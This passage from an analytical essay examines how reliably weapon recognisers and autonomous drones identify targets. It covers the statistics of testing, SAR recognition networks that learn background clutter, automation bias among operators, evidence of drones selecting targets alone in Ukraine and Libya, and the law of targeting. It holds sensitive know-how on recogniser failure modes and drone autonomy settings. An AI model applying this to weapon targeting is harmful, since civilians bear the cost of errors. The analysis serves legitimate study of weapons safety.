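The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 30 trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below one in 10, and 300 show only that it is probably below one in 100.

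Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly sorties in 2003, or one in 20,500. To show that a new system had a lower rate, testers would need about 61,500 trials without an error. At a hundred trials a day, every day, that would take about 20 months. The stricter rate worked out earlier for the traffic over Iraq, one in 450,000, would require 1.35 million trials.

These numbers assume that the weapon makes no false matches. If it makes one, the testers need about 97,000 trials to support the same claim, and if it makes two they need about 129,000. A weapon that meets the limit can also fail such a test. If its true rate of false matches is one in 41,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 61,500 trials without one. To have about a three in four chance, it would need a rate of a tenth of the limit.

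Trials on this scale are not feasible with real weapons. If each of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's forty warheads counted as one trial, 61,500 trials would take about 1,540 bombs, or 30 per cent of the 5,084 in the programme. At the average price of $400,000 each, they would cost about $615 million. More bombs than this would be needed, because forty warheads falling over the same patch of ground are hardly forty independent trials.

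Testers can get more trials by carrying a seeker over objects on an aircraft and recording what it would have attacked. For the Small Diameter Bomb II, a newer American glide bomb whose seeker can classify targets, DOT&E reported 20 rounds of such flights, with over 2,260 target runs in varied terrain and weather. The bomb's testing also included "confuser targets" to stress the classification software. The published results for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon include no test of this kind. If all 2,260 runs had been past harmless objects, and the seeker had classified them all correctly, the upper bound on its rate of mistaking harmless objects for targets would be about one in 750. DOT&E also notes that the seeker ran for 483 hours without a failure, but this appears to refer to equipment failures, not classification errors.

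Repeated runs past the same lorry are no more independent than repeated radar looks at one aircraft, so each adds less evidence than a run past a different lorry would. Raytheon, which makes the bomb, also used the flight results to refine a computer model of the weapon. A model can produce a million runs overnight, but they test the seeker only to the extent that the model reproduces the seeker's mistakes, including those it would make on objects that were not in the flight trials.

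The bound also applies only to the mixture of objects and surroundings in the trials. Sixty thousand passes over desert without an error put no bound on the error rate over a town. This limit matters most for learned recognisers, because nobody wrote down what they respond to.

### Two reports from the US armed forces

The best-known military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, whose remarks Defense One reported in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recogniser had performed well when looking for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which had a nearly overhead view. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent.

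In Simpson's account, the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the test can't show how much of the fall in accuracy was due to the angle. People often retell it as a failure caused by the angle. Later accounts also change other details. Military Times writes that the recogniser scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Simpson described a test with a second set of sensor data. Simpson gave no number of images, no exact score for the first sensor, and no definition of "right", so the 25 per cent is best treated as an official's rough figure for one bad test.

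The confidence figure is more worrying than the accuracy figure because it undermines a natural safeguard, which is to let a weapon act only when its recogniser is very confident and to pass doubtful cases to a person. A recogniser that is 90 per cent confident but 25 per cent right would send few of its errors for review. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, which makes the failure a case of distribution shift.

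The other report concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to identify objects in satellite and drone images. Military Times, citing Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises the Bloomberg report of that title, which opens with a 2020 exercise. The software suggested a target in satellite images, soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

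*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, also reports that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine, as well as with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In 2021 and 2022, more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and training one could take 10,000 labelled images. Manson also reports for Bloomberg, so the two accounts may draw on the same material.

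"Correctly identify" can mean two things here. If Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images, the figure is a hit rate and doesn't measure false positives. If 60 of every 100 objects it labelled were labelled correctly, then 40 were not, which would concern a commander more. The fall in bad weather is also hard to interpret without knowing how far the analysts' own score drops in the same snow. American forces used Maven's successor system in the 2026 war with Iran, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes, and the figures in a 2024 report are too old to show how well that version recognises anything.

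### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

In a much older story, researchers trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It did so perfectly, but the pictures with tanks had been taken in different weather, or at a different time of day, from those without, and the network had learned only that difference. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story's many versions and concludes that the episode probably never happened. The story has no confirmed source, but researchers have documented the same kind of mistake with radar images of real military vehicles.

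Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received at many points along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture of the ground. MSTAR, a collection of SAR images that the US military released in the 1990s, shows ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Researchers have used it as the standard test of SAR recognition for more than 25 years. In the usual set-up, a neural network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and then classifies others taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks classify about 99 per cent of them correctly.

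Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of that score depends on the vehicle. Shaya trained ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network, on 3,671 MSTAR images and tested it on 3,203. In one version of the experiment, Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground with no vehicle in it. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

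Shaya repeated the test on a newer and much larger collection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025, *ATRNet-STAR*) built it by flying a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian car, bus, lorry and special vehicle in five kinds of scene. One aim was to avoid the faults of MSTAR, whose public images mostly come from one place. They count 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. Shaya used 97,375.

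The table gives the percentage of vehicles that Shaya's networks named correctly, averaged over three runs. For the last row, the networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in a city, a factory and woodland.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Surroundings blanked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, usual test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
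| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The first two rows show that a network can score well with either the vehicle or the ground alone. They don't show which it uses when it has both, because Shaya trained a separate network for each column. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence. They took a classifier that scored 98 per cent on whole MSTAR images and removed the ground from the images. Its accuracy dropped to 33 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when they hid the vehicle. Some of that drop may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on blanked images, but the results suggest that it depended heavily on both the vehicle and the ground.

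It isn't fully clear why classifiers can identify a tank from the ground around it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this to similarities between the ground in the training and test images, and to the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness. When the researchers varied this ratio at random, classifiers relied less on the ground, but large models still learned to use it. Shaya notes that the details of how the US military collected the MSTAR images, which might settle the question, aren't public.

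The ground works as a proxy for the target in testing, as "Soviet-built" did for "enemy" in the Cold War, but the last row of the table shows how it fails elsewhere. The networks got 96.8 per cent right in scenes they had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new scenes. Blanking out the surroundings raised the score in new scenes by eight points, so the ground there was causing errors.

But the background can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy still fell from 94.7 per cent in familiar scenes to 30.8 per cent in new ones when Shaya blanked out the surroundings. This may be partly because the square Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's outline fits in a 45-by-45-pixel box, so about two thirds of the remaining image was still ground. Trees and buildings also alter the vehicle's own echo. Liu and colleagues show walls that cast radar shadows over parked vehicles, and treetops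 whose echoes overlap those of the vehicles.

### What newer methods recover

Liu and colleagues ran ten classifiers on their images, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. Two of the classifiers are useful to compare because they share a design. HiViT is a general image-recognition network, and SARATR-X is a version first trained on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. Liu's group developed SARATR-X and so has an interest in the comparison. The figures are percentages of vehicles named correctly.

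| What changed between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division of the images) | 86.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar band (one frequency range to another) | 70.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 67.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Downward angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 31.4 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 22.8 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
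| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 15.8 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

Prior training on radar images recovers most of the performance lost when the band or polarisation changes, but very little of the performance lost when the scene or angle changes. Smaller training sets explain only a little of this difference. The networks had about 24,000 training images for each of the polarisation and downward-angle tests, but the best score was 84.6 per cent for polarisation and 43.1 per cent for downward angle.

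The recovery on band and polarisation may also be less impressive than it looks, because the vehicles stood in the same scenes during training and testing, so a network could still use the ground to identify them. Shaya did not repeat the blanking experiment on these images, but found that SARATR-X relies on the ground more than ConvNeXt does. With the vehicles blanked out of the MSTAR images, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent, about six points more than ConvNeXt, although the two networks scored the same on whole images. Liu and colleagues also did not test a radar with a different resolution or one carried on a different kind of aircraft, which would have been closer to the change of sensor that Simpson described.

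The best score in new scenes, 33.6 per cent, came from HDANet, a classifier that also learns to outline the vehicle. Shaya scored nearly as high by blanking out the surroundings. Both methods focus the network on the vehicle, but about two thirds of the answers are still wrong.

Another approach is to train on simulated images, which an engineer can produce for any vehicle at any angle. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used two simulators that simplify the physics differently. Their classifier, trained on simulated images, correctly identified almost 88 per cent of real MSTAR images. That is well below 99 per cent, but it is probably a fairer measure of how well a network can recognise the vehicles, since the classifier had less chance to memorise MSTAR's real grass. The test still used only one plain background.

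### Angles and gaps in the library

Shaya also examined the downward angle in more detail, this time with a fixed number of images. Shaya trained each network on 230 images of every vehicle, taken at one, two or three of the four available angles, and tested it at the remaining angles. On average the networks got 57 per cent right when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained at only one angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle.

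Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45 degrees, images from 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 per cent. A mixture of images from 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 per cent, because half of them came from an angle further from the test angle.

More training images might help. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on all 24,361 images taken at 15 degrees, whereas Shaya used 9,200. Their network did about nine percentage points better at 30 degrees (63.2 against 54.6 per cent) and four points better at 45, but slightly worse at 60. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained and tested differently, but it suggests that extra images from one angle help less as the test angle moves further from it.

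Shaya's last experiment imitates the data an armed force would probably hold, with good coverage of most vehicles and gaps for a few. The networks trained on images of 30 vehicles from two angles, 45 degrees apart, and of ten more vehicles from only one of those angles. At the angle missing for the ten, the networks recognised the 30 vehicles 68.6 per cent of the time and the ten only 9.0 per cent. When no vehicle had training images at that angle, the average had been 22.4 per cent, so adding images of most vehicles made the networks worse at recognising the others from that angle.

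Shaya suggests that the networks learned to associate the look of images taken at the second angle with the 30 vehicles. They misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of the other ten vehicles as one of the 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. The effect nearly disappeared when the angles were only 15 degrees apart. Accuracy on the ten vehicles was then 68.6 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent when no vehicle had training images at the test angle.

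An army's library is likely to have the fewest images of vehicles that its intelligence officers had no reason to photograph, such as a local make of bus. If Shaya's result carries over, a recogniser would tend to misidentify such a bus as a better-documented vehicle, possibly a missile launcher. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment recorded only which vehicle the network named, not how sure it was. The network also had no "none of these" option, and a recogniser with one might do better. Shaya suggests another safeguard, which needs no new network. Because the radar's angle is always known, software can compare it with the angle of the nearest stored image of each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A munition that attacks without an analyst could hold fire instead.

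None of these accuracy figures is a false-positive rate for a weapon. Mistaking one make of car for another counts as an error on ATRNet-STAR, but it would make no difference to a weapon that ignores all cars. The danger to civilians may therefore be lower than the figures suggest. It may also be higher, because a network that often mistakes buses for tanks can have the same accuracy as one that mostly confuses makes of car.

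Liu and colleagues ran one test that mixed MSTAR's ten vehicles with their own 40, and the best classifier got 85.2 per cent right. Even a full list of its mistakes would be a poor guide to how well it separates military from civilian vehicles. An American radar recorded the MSTAR vehicles on grass in the 1990s, and a Chinese drone recorded the others in sharper detail 30 years later, so a network could tell the two sets apart by background or image sharpness alone. A more useful test would record tanks and buses in the same streets with the same radar, and report how many buses the recogniser classified as tanks.

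### People who check a machine's answer

In many systems a recogniser only advises, and a person decides. How well this catches the machine's errors depends on how often people follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

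After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could keep the first answer or change it. The experimenters said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

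People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but do not yet know where it fails.

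Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, the participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. They could hardly do the task alone, so it wasn't foolish of them to defer to an adviser described as well tested.

A follow-up dealt with both problems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first experiment. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per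 cent.

Those percentages appear to include the trials in which the machine was right. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These figures are better for judging a person as a safeguard. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a machine or a human.

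The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure is weak evidence for that. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the machine contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with machine advice, would produce about 524 trials before any selection, and the paper's table has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the machine and the cadet agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. Because these cadets were so accurate, this probably explains many of the apparent rejections.

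The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also came from a single country. Their lower rate may reflect their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but it may also reflect the three years in between or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

An air-defence crew would probably find it harder to resist a wrong label than the cadets did. The cadets could look at the aircraft, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol and a missing reply. The machine in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be less likely to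 scrutinize a wrong label from a fielded system that is nearly always right.

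## What is known of drones that recognise targets in current wars

Unlike the researchers in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, outsiders rarely know whether a person or a machine made a mistake in a drone strike. Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine and consists of wreckage, released video, makers' statements, soldiers' accounts and official reports. None of these shows directly whether software or a person chose the target.

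Wreckage is the best guide to what a drone could do. Investigators may find a camera, a processor, a radio and sometimes readable software. Some pilots steer through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. If a drone had neither a radio nor a cable, nobody steered it at the end of its flight, but somebody may have chosen the target before launch and loaded its position or picture. The operator of a drone with a radio or cable may have steered it throughout the flight or hardly at all.

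A drone's processor is also weak evidence that the drone recognises targets. Ukrainian investigators often find a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer made by the American company Nvidia. It can run image-recognition software, but a drone can also use it to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same module in a cruise missile in August 2026.

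People can interpret the same video of a drone's flight as showing automatic guidance or human control. ZALA Aero, which makes the Russian loitering munition Lancet, credits it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, and Russian reports describe better automatic guidance in the last part of its flight. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such strike for Bondar's CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), thought the manoeuvres looked like those of a human operator. Their opinion isn't conclusive either, since it rests mainly on the shape of the flight path.

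Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their software can do when selling it, and to stress human control when journalists ask about ethics. Soldiers know how their own unit uses a drone but may not know what its software is doing. Ukrainian officials have examined much of the wreckage of Russian drones, but they also want foreign governments to worry about these weapons.

### Three functions that look alike

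In the simplest function, the pilot flies towards an object and marks it on the screen. The software then stores the object's image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, notes that such drones "cannot independently distinguish targets". Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, normally works this way. Bondar writes that its software follows a moving patch that stands out from the background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. The software therefore has no stored description of a class of target, but it can still fail by slipping onto a neighbouring object.

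Other software suggests targets by drawing a box around whatever a machine-learning recogniser classes as a vehicle or a soldier, and the operator decides whether to attack. This software does have a target profile, and its false positives do harm when the operator accepts them.

A drone can also search for a class of target and attack without human approval, as Harpy does with radars, so a false positive leads directly to an attack.

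News reports call all of these "AI drones", and the equipment is much the same. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that can guide a drone over the last stretch of its flight or recognise objects for its operator. In Nover's March 2025 interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar says that a drone with one chip for recognition and another for flying could already find and strike a target alone, but that Ukrainian forces did not allow it. A single setting may therefore determine whether a drone suggests a target or attacks it, and nobody could see that setting from the ground.

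### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that a drone first hunted people on its own in 2020 rests on a short passage about Libya from a UN panel. In March of that year, the UN-recognised government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) states, in a paragraph reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that uncrewed combat aircraft, or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys and "remotely engaged" them. It adds that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

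The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) reported that a drone may have attacked soldiers without human control. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said this would, "if confirmed", probably be the first known use of a machine-learning weapon to kill, but that it was unclear whether anyone had died.

The paragraph is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft made any particular attack. The sentence about connectivity could describe the simplest of the three functions, because a drone tracking a target its operator has marked also needs no data connection. The panel's next words, "fire, forget and find", do suggest a search, but they describe what the weapon could do, not an observed attack.

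The panel's evidence is also in dispute. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis from Theatrum Belli, notes that the war and the pandemic forced the experts to gather most of their material remotely, largely from witnesses and social media. It questions whether anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. *Killer robot autonomous drone attack libya un report context*, TechYes' copy of an analysis by The Verge, traces the news stories to two paragraphs of a 548-page report.

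STM, which makes the Kargu, says the drone uses learned object classification to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. That makes the panel's account possible, but the public evidence does not show that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself in Libya. Even if one did, the case would provide no evidence about false positives, because the panel describes attacks on the troops and convoys that the drones' users were fighting.

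### What Russian and Ukrainian drones do every day

Staying locked on a marked target is the function with the best evidence of regular use. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone now has basic AI functions as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. These figures count launches, not uses of the AI functions, and pilots may have steered many of the drones all the way.

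Lancet also depends on people to choose its targets. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target and passes its coordinates and picture to the munition. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over the final approach.

Dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its software can take over for the last 500 metres. NPR's reporter watched the manufacturer demonstrate one in October. A pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The report mentions no other vehicle that the drone could have confused with the car.

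The journalist C. J. Chivers described an attack in December 2025, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Drones flown by people had missed a warehouse that Russian soldiers were using. A Ukrainian drone called Bumblebee then lost its link on the way there, but it kept adjusting its own course and speed and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but the video did not show whether anybody inside was harmed. Chivers wrote that drones with new autonomous features were by then used in combat every day.

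Some evidence from soldiers indicates that software also suggests targets. One told Radio Svoboda's Martyshchenko, for the October 2026 article *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found, hit"), that an operator may not see a target at all when the software detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square.

That distance agrees with Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to its key findings, reproduced in Low (2025), the average range of recognition in combat has risen from 300 metres to 1 km, and autonomous navigation makes a strike an estimated three to four times as likely to succeed. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes the study's estimate that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight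 or nine.

Cutting eight or nine drones to one or two is a four- to ninefold improvement, so the two estimates of success agree only at about fourfold. Both may still be right that success improves, since a drone that no longer needs its radio link for the last stretch should miss less often.

None of these figures is a false-positive rate. A drone that reaches the object its pilot marked counts as a success even if the pilot marked the wrong one. A longer range may also give the software more chances to be wrong. If the camera's angle of view stays the same and objects are evenly spread, software that recognises objects at 1 km has about 11 times as many to sort through as software limited to 300 metres, because the area in view grows with the square of the distance.

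### Drones that search alone

Bondar said in a March 2025 interview that full autonomy was far from the front line, but by April 2026 had concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The drone was the V2U, a small attack drone that carries a Jetson Orin computer and runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program that detects objects in images.

The main evidence is that the Russian V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication, so an operator could not have approved a target after launch. It is less clear whether operators approved targets for the V2Us intercepted that June and July. Those had modems for the mobile-phone network, and Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* describes a two-way link. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous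 drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Ukrainian intelligence indicated that a person could also fly the V2U by watching its camera.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets themselves and acted as a group. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so operators watching the video could have redirected the May group. Without a record of the communications link or the software from one of the seven drones, the incident fits either explanation.

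Published accounts also differ on what the V2U looks for. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes a search for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Bondar writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That description fits YOLOv5 poorly, because YOLOv5 normally gives each object it detects a class label. Which account is right matters for civilians, because few civilian objects look like a rocket launcher, whereas almost any street contains vehicles and human activity.

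The evidence is stronger for an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian experts concluded that the drone, a Molniya, had chosen its final target itself. It flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The Molniyas the experts examined had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. The Jetson Orin computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could view its stored images of the terrain and read code that showed what kinds of target it could recognise.

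A drone with no antenna and no reported control cable, together with code that lists kinds of target, is about the strongest evidence wreckage can give that software chose the target. The conclusion still depends on Ukrainian specialists. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but that does not establish what the software did.

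According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks. On the way, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Nobody has suggested that the software mistook the building or the victims for a propane tank, so a false positive probably did not cause these deaths. It is not known whether the drone would have recognised the tanks.

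Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Bondar's April study had already linked the V2U to civilian "casualties", but that word may mean injuries or refer to incidents with weaker evidence.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing similar weapons, which select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against the convoys, can apparently pilot itself over occupied territory, but this does not mean that it chooses its own targets. Meduza writes that, before the Zaporizhzhia attack, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

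### The same vehicles on both sides

A drone that searches for targets on its own over Ukraine needs some way to tell the two armies apart. Soviet-designed tanks and personnel carriers are common in both, and each army has captured vehicles from the other, so correctly identifying a vehicle's model does not show whose it is. Syria's tanks posed the same problem in the Gulf War, but there only one ally among many used the same models as the enemy.

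Calibre Defence argues that drones can quite feasibly recognise armour and howitzers because these look so different from anything else they are likely to encounter. Transport is harder because both armies move many of their soldiers to and from the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it detected people in uniform getting in. Widening a target profile from armour to include this traffic would make it match civilians' vehicles too. The choice of profile was just as awkward for Brimstone in Iraq.

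The search area can make up for part of this, but the right area depends on the profile. Suppose 100 vans are on the roads close to the front, 60 carrying enemy soldiers, 38 carrying friendly soldiers and two carrying civilians. Another 100 are far behind enemy lines, 20 carrying enemy soldiers and 80 carrying civilians. If a drone matches every van, 40 per cent of its matches near the front are wrong, and 80 per cent of those further back. Searching deeper removes the risk to friendly troops but doubles the share of false positives. With a profile for tanks, the deeper area is safer, since civilians don't drive tanks and few friendly tanks would be there.

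Crews also keep changing how their vehicles look. Both armies cover tanks with metal cages, sheets and netting to protect them against drones, and some look more like sheds as a result. A recogniser that learned from pictures of uncovered tanks may miss them. CSIS claims that software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also that the software needs constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate. Maven's difficulty with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets suggests that the need for new data deserves more weight than the claim about decoys and camouflage.

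Retraining on covered tanks should reduce the misses but could add false positives. The network might learn to recognise the cage instead of the vehicle, as the radar networks in Shaya's experiments could learn to recognise the ground. It might then mistake a supply van or an ambulance under similar netting for a tank. Cages would not help it tell the armies apart either, because both use them.

### Wrong matches and the limits crews set

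Reliable reports of recognition errors are scarce. The clearest comes from Bondar's interview with Nover, which describes software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the people who saw the mistake decided they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar gives no date, unit or product, so it is unclear whether the software was trained on too few images of Ukrainian uniforms, whether the picture was poor, or how often the same mistake occurred. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a drone in Ukraine hitting its own side because software misidentified the target.

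This absence is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. Units choose which videos to publish and have little reason to release one of a drone hitting a friendly vehicle. If jamming cuts the link before impact, the operator may never see what the drone hit. A V2U without a modem sends nothing back, and if its warhead works, the explosion probably destroys any recording on board. Its users then cannot count its false positives unless another drone is watching. People on the ground can see what it hit, but not how the software classified it.

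The main safeguard in Ukraine has been that a person confirms the target. Every branch of the Ukrainian armed forces that Bondar spoke to for the 2025 study wanted to keep a human in the loop because the number of false positives was still "way too high". Bondar describes this as a safety measure more than an ethical one. A Lupynis tester told NPR in October 2026 that humans select the target.

How much a human decision protects anyone depends on when the person makes it. If an operator marks the target, the decision comes before the radio link fails, so jamming removes only the chance to call off the attack. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which limits how much can change around the target. A drone that searches alone selects its target later, quite possibly after jamming has cut the link. A rule that a person must be able to stop the attack would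 then forbid the drone to fire in the conditions it was built for, which gives commanders a strong incentive to drop the rule.

If no one confirms the target, the remaining limits are the route, search area and list of targets that people set before launch. The Zaporizhzhia drone was sent to a particular petrol station, which is a narrow limit, but the station was in a city. If the V2Us of May 2025 did leave their planned route by themselves, the route did not limit their search.

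In March 2025 Ukraine had no regulation restricting military AI, only a government white paper without legal force, so its armed forces could relax the rule on confirmation without changing any law. The tests in Crimea suggest that they have begun to do so, at least on a trial basis. As of August 2026, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Crimea is far from Ukraine's own troops, but many civilians live there, and Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the places the drones hit.

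## What the law requires of a target description

When nobody confirms a drone's target, the stored target description has to take the place of a legal judgement as well as a military one. Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attacker may strike an object often depends on how the enemy is using it, which few sensors can measure.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, an attacker may target an object only if it is a "military objective". The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the treaty's main targeting rules as customary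 law, which also binds states that have not joined.

### A missile, a tank, a lorry and a person

"Nature" covers things built for war, such as warships. The other three grounds cover ordinary things that have become militarily important. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

A sensor signature is the most reliable guide to legal status when the target is a missile in flight. An attacking missile has no civilian use and carries nobody, so identifying it correctly settles its legal status. The remaining problem is measurement error. In 2003, Patriot systems misidentified aircraft as missiles and shot them down.

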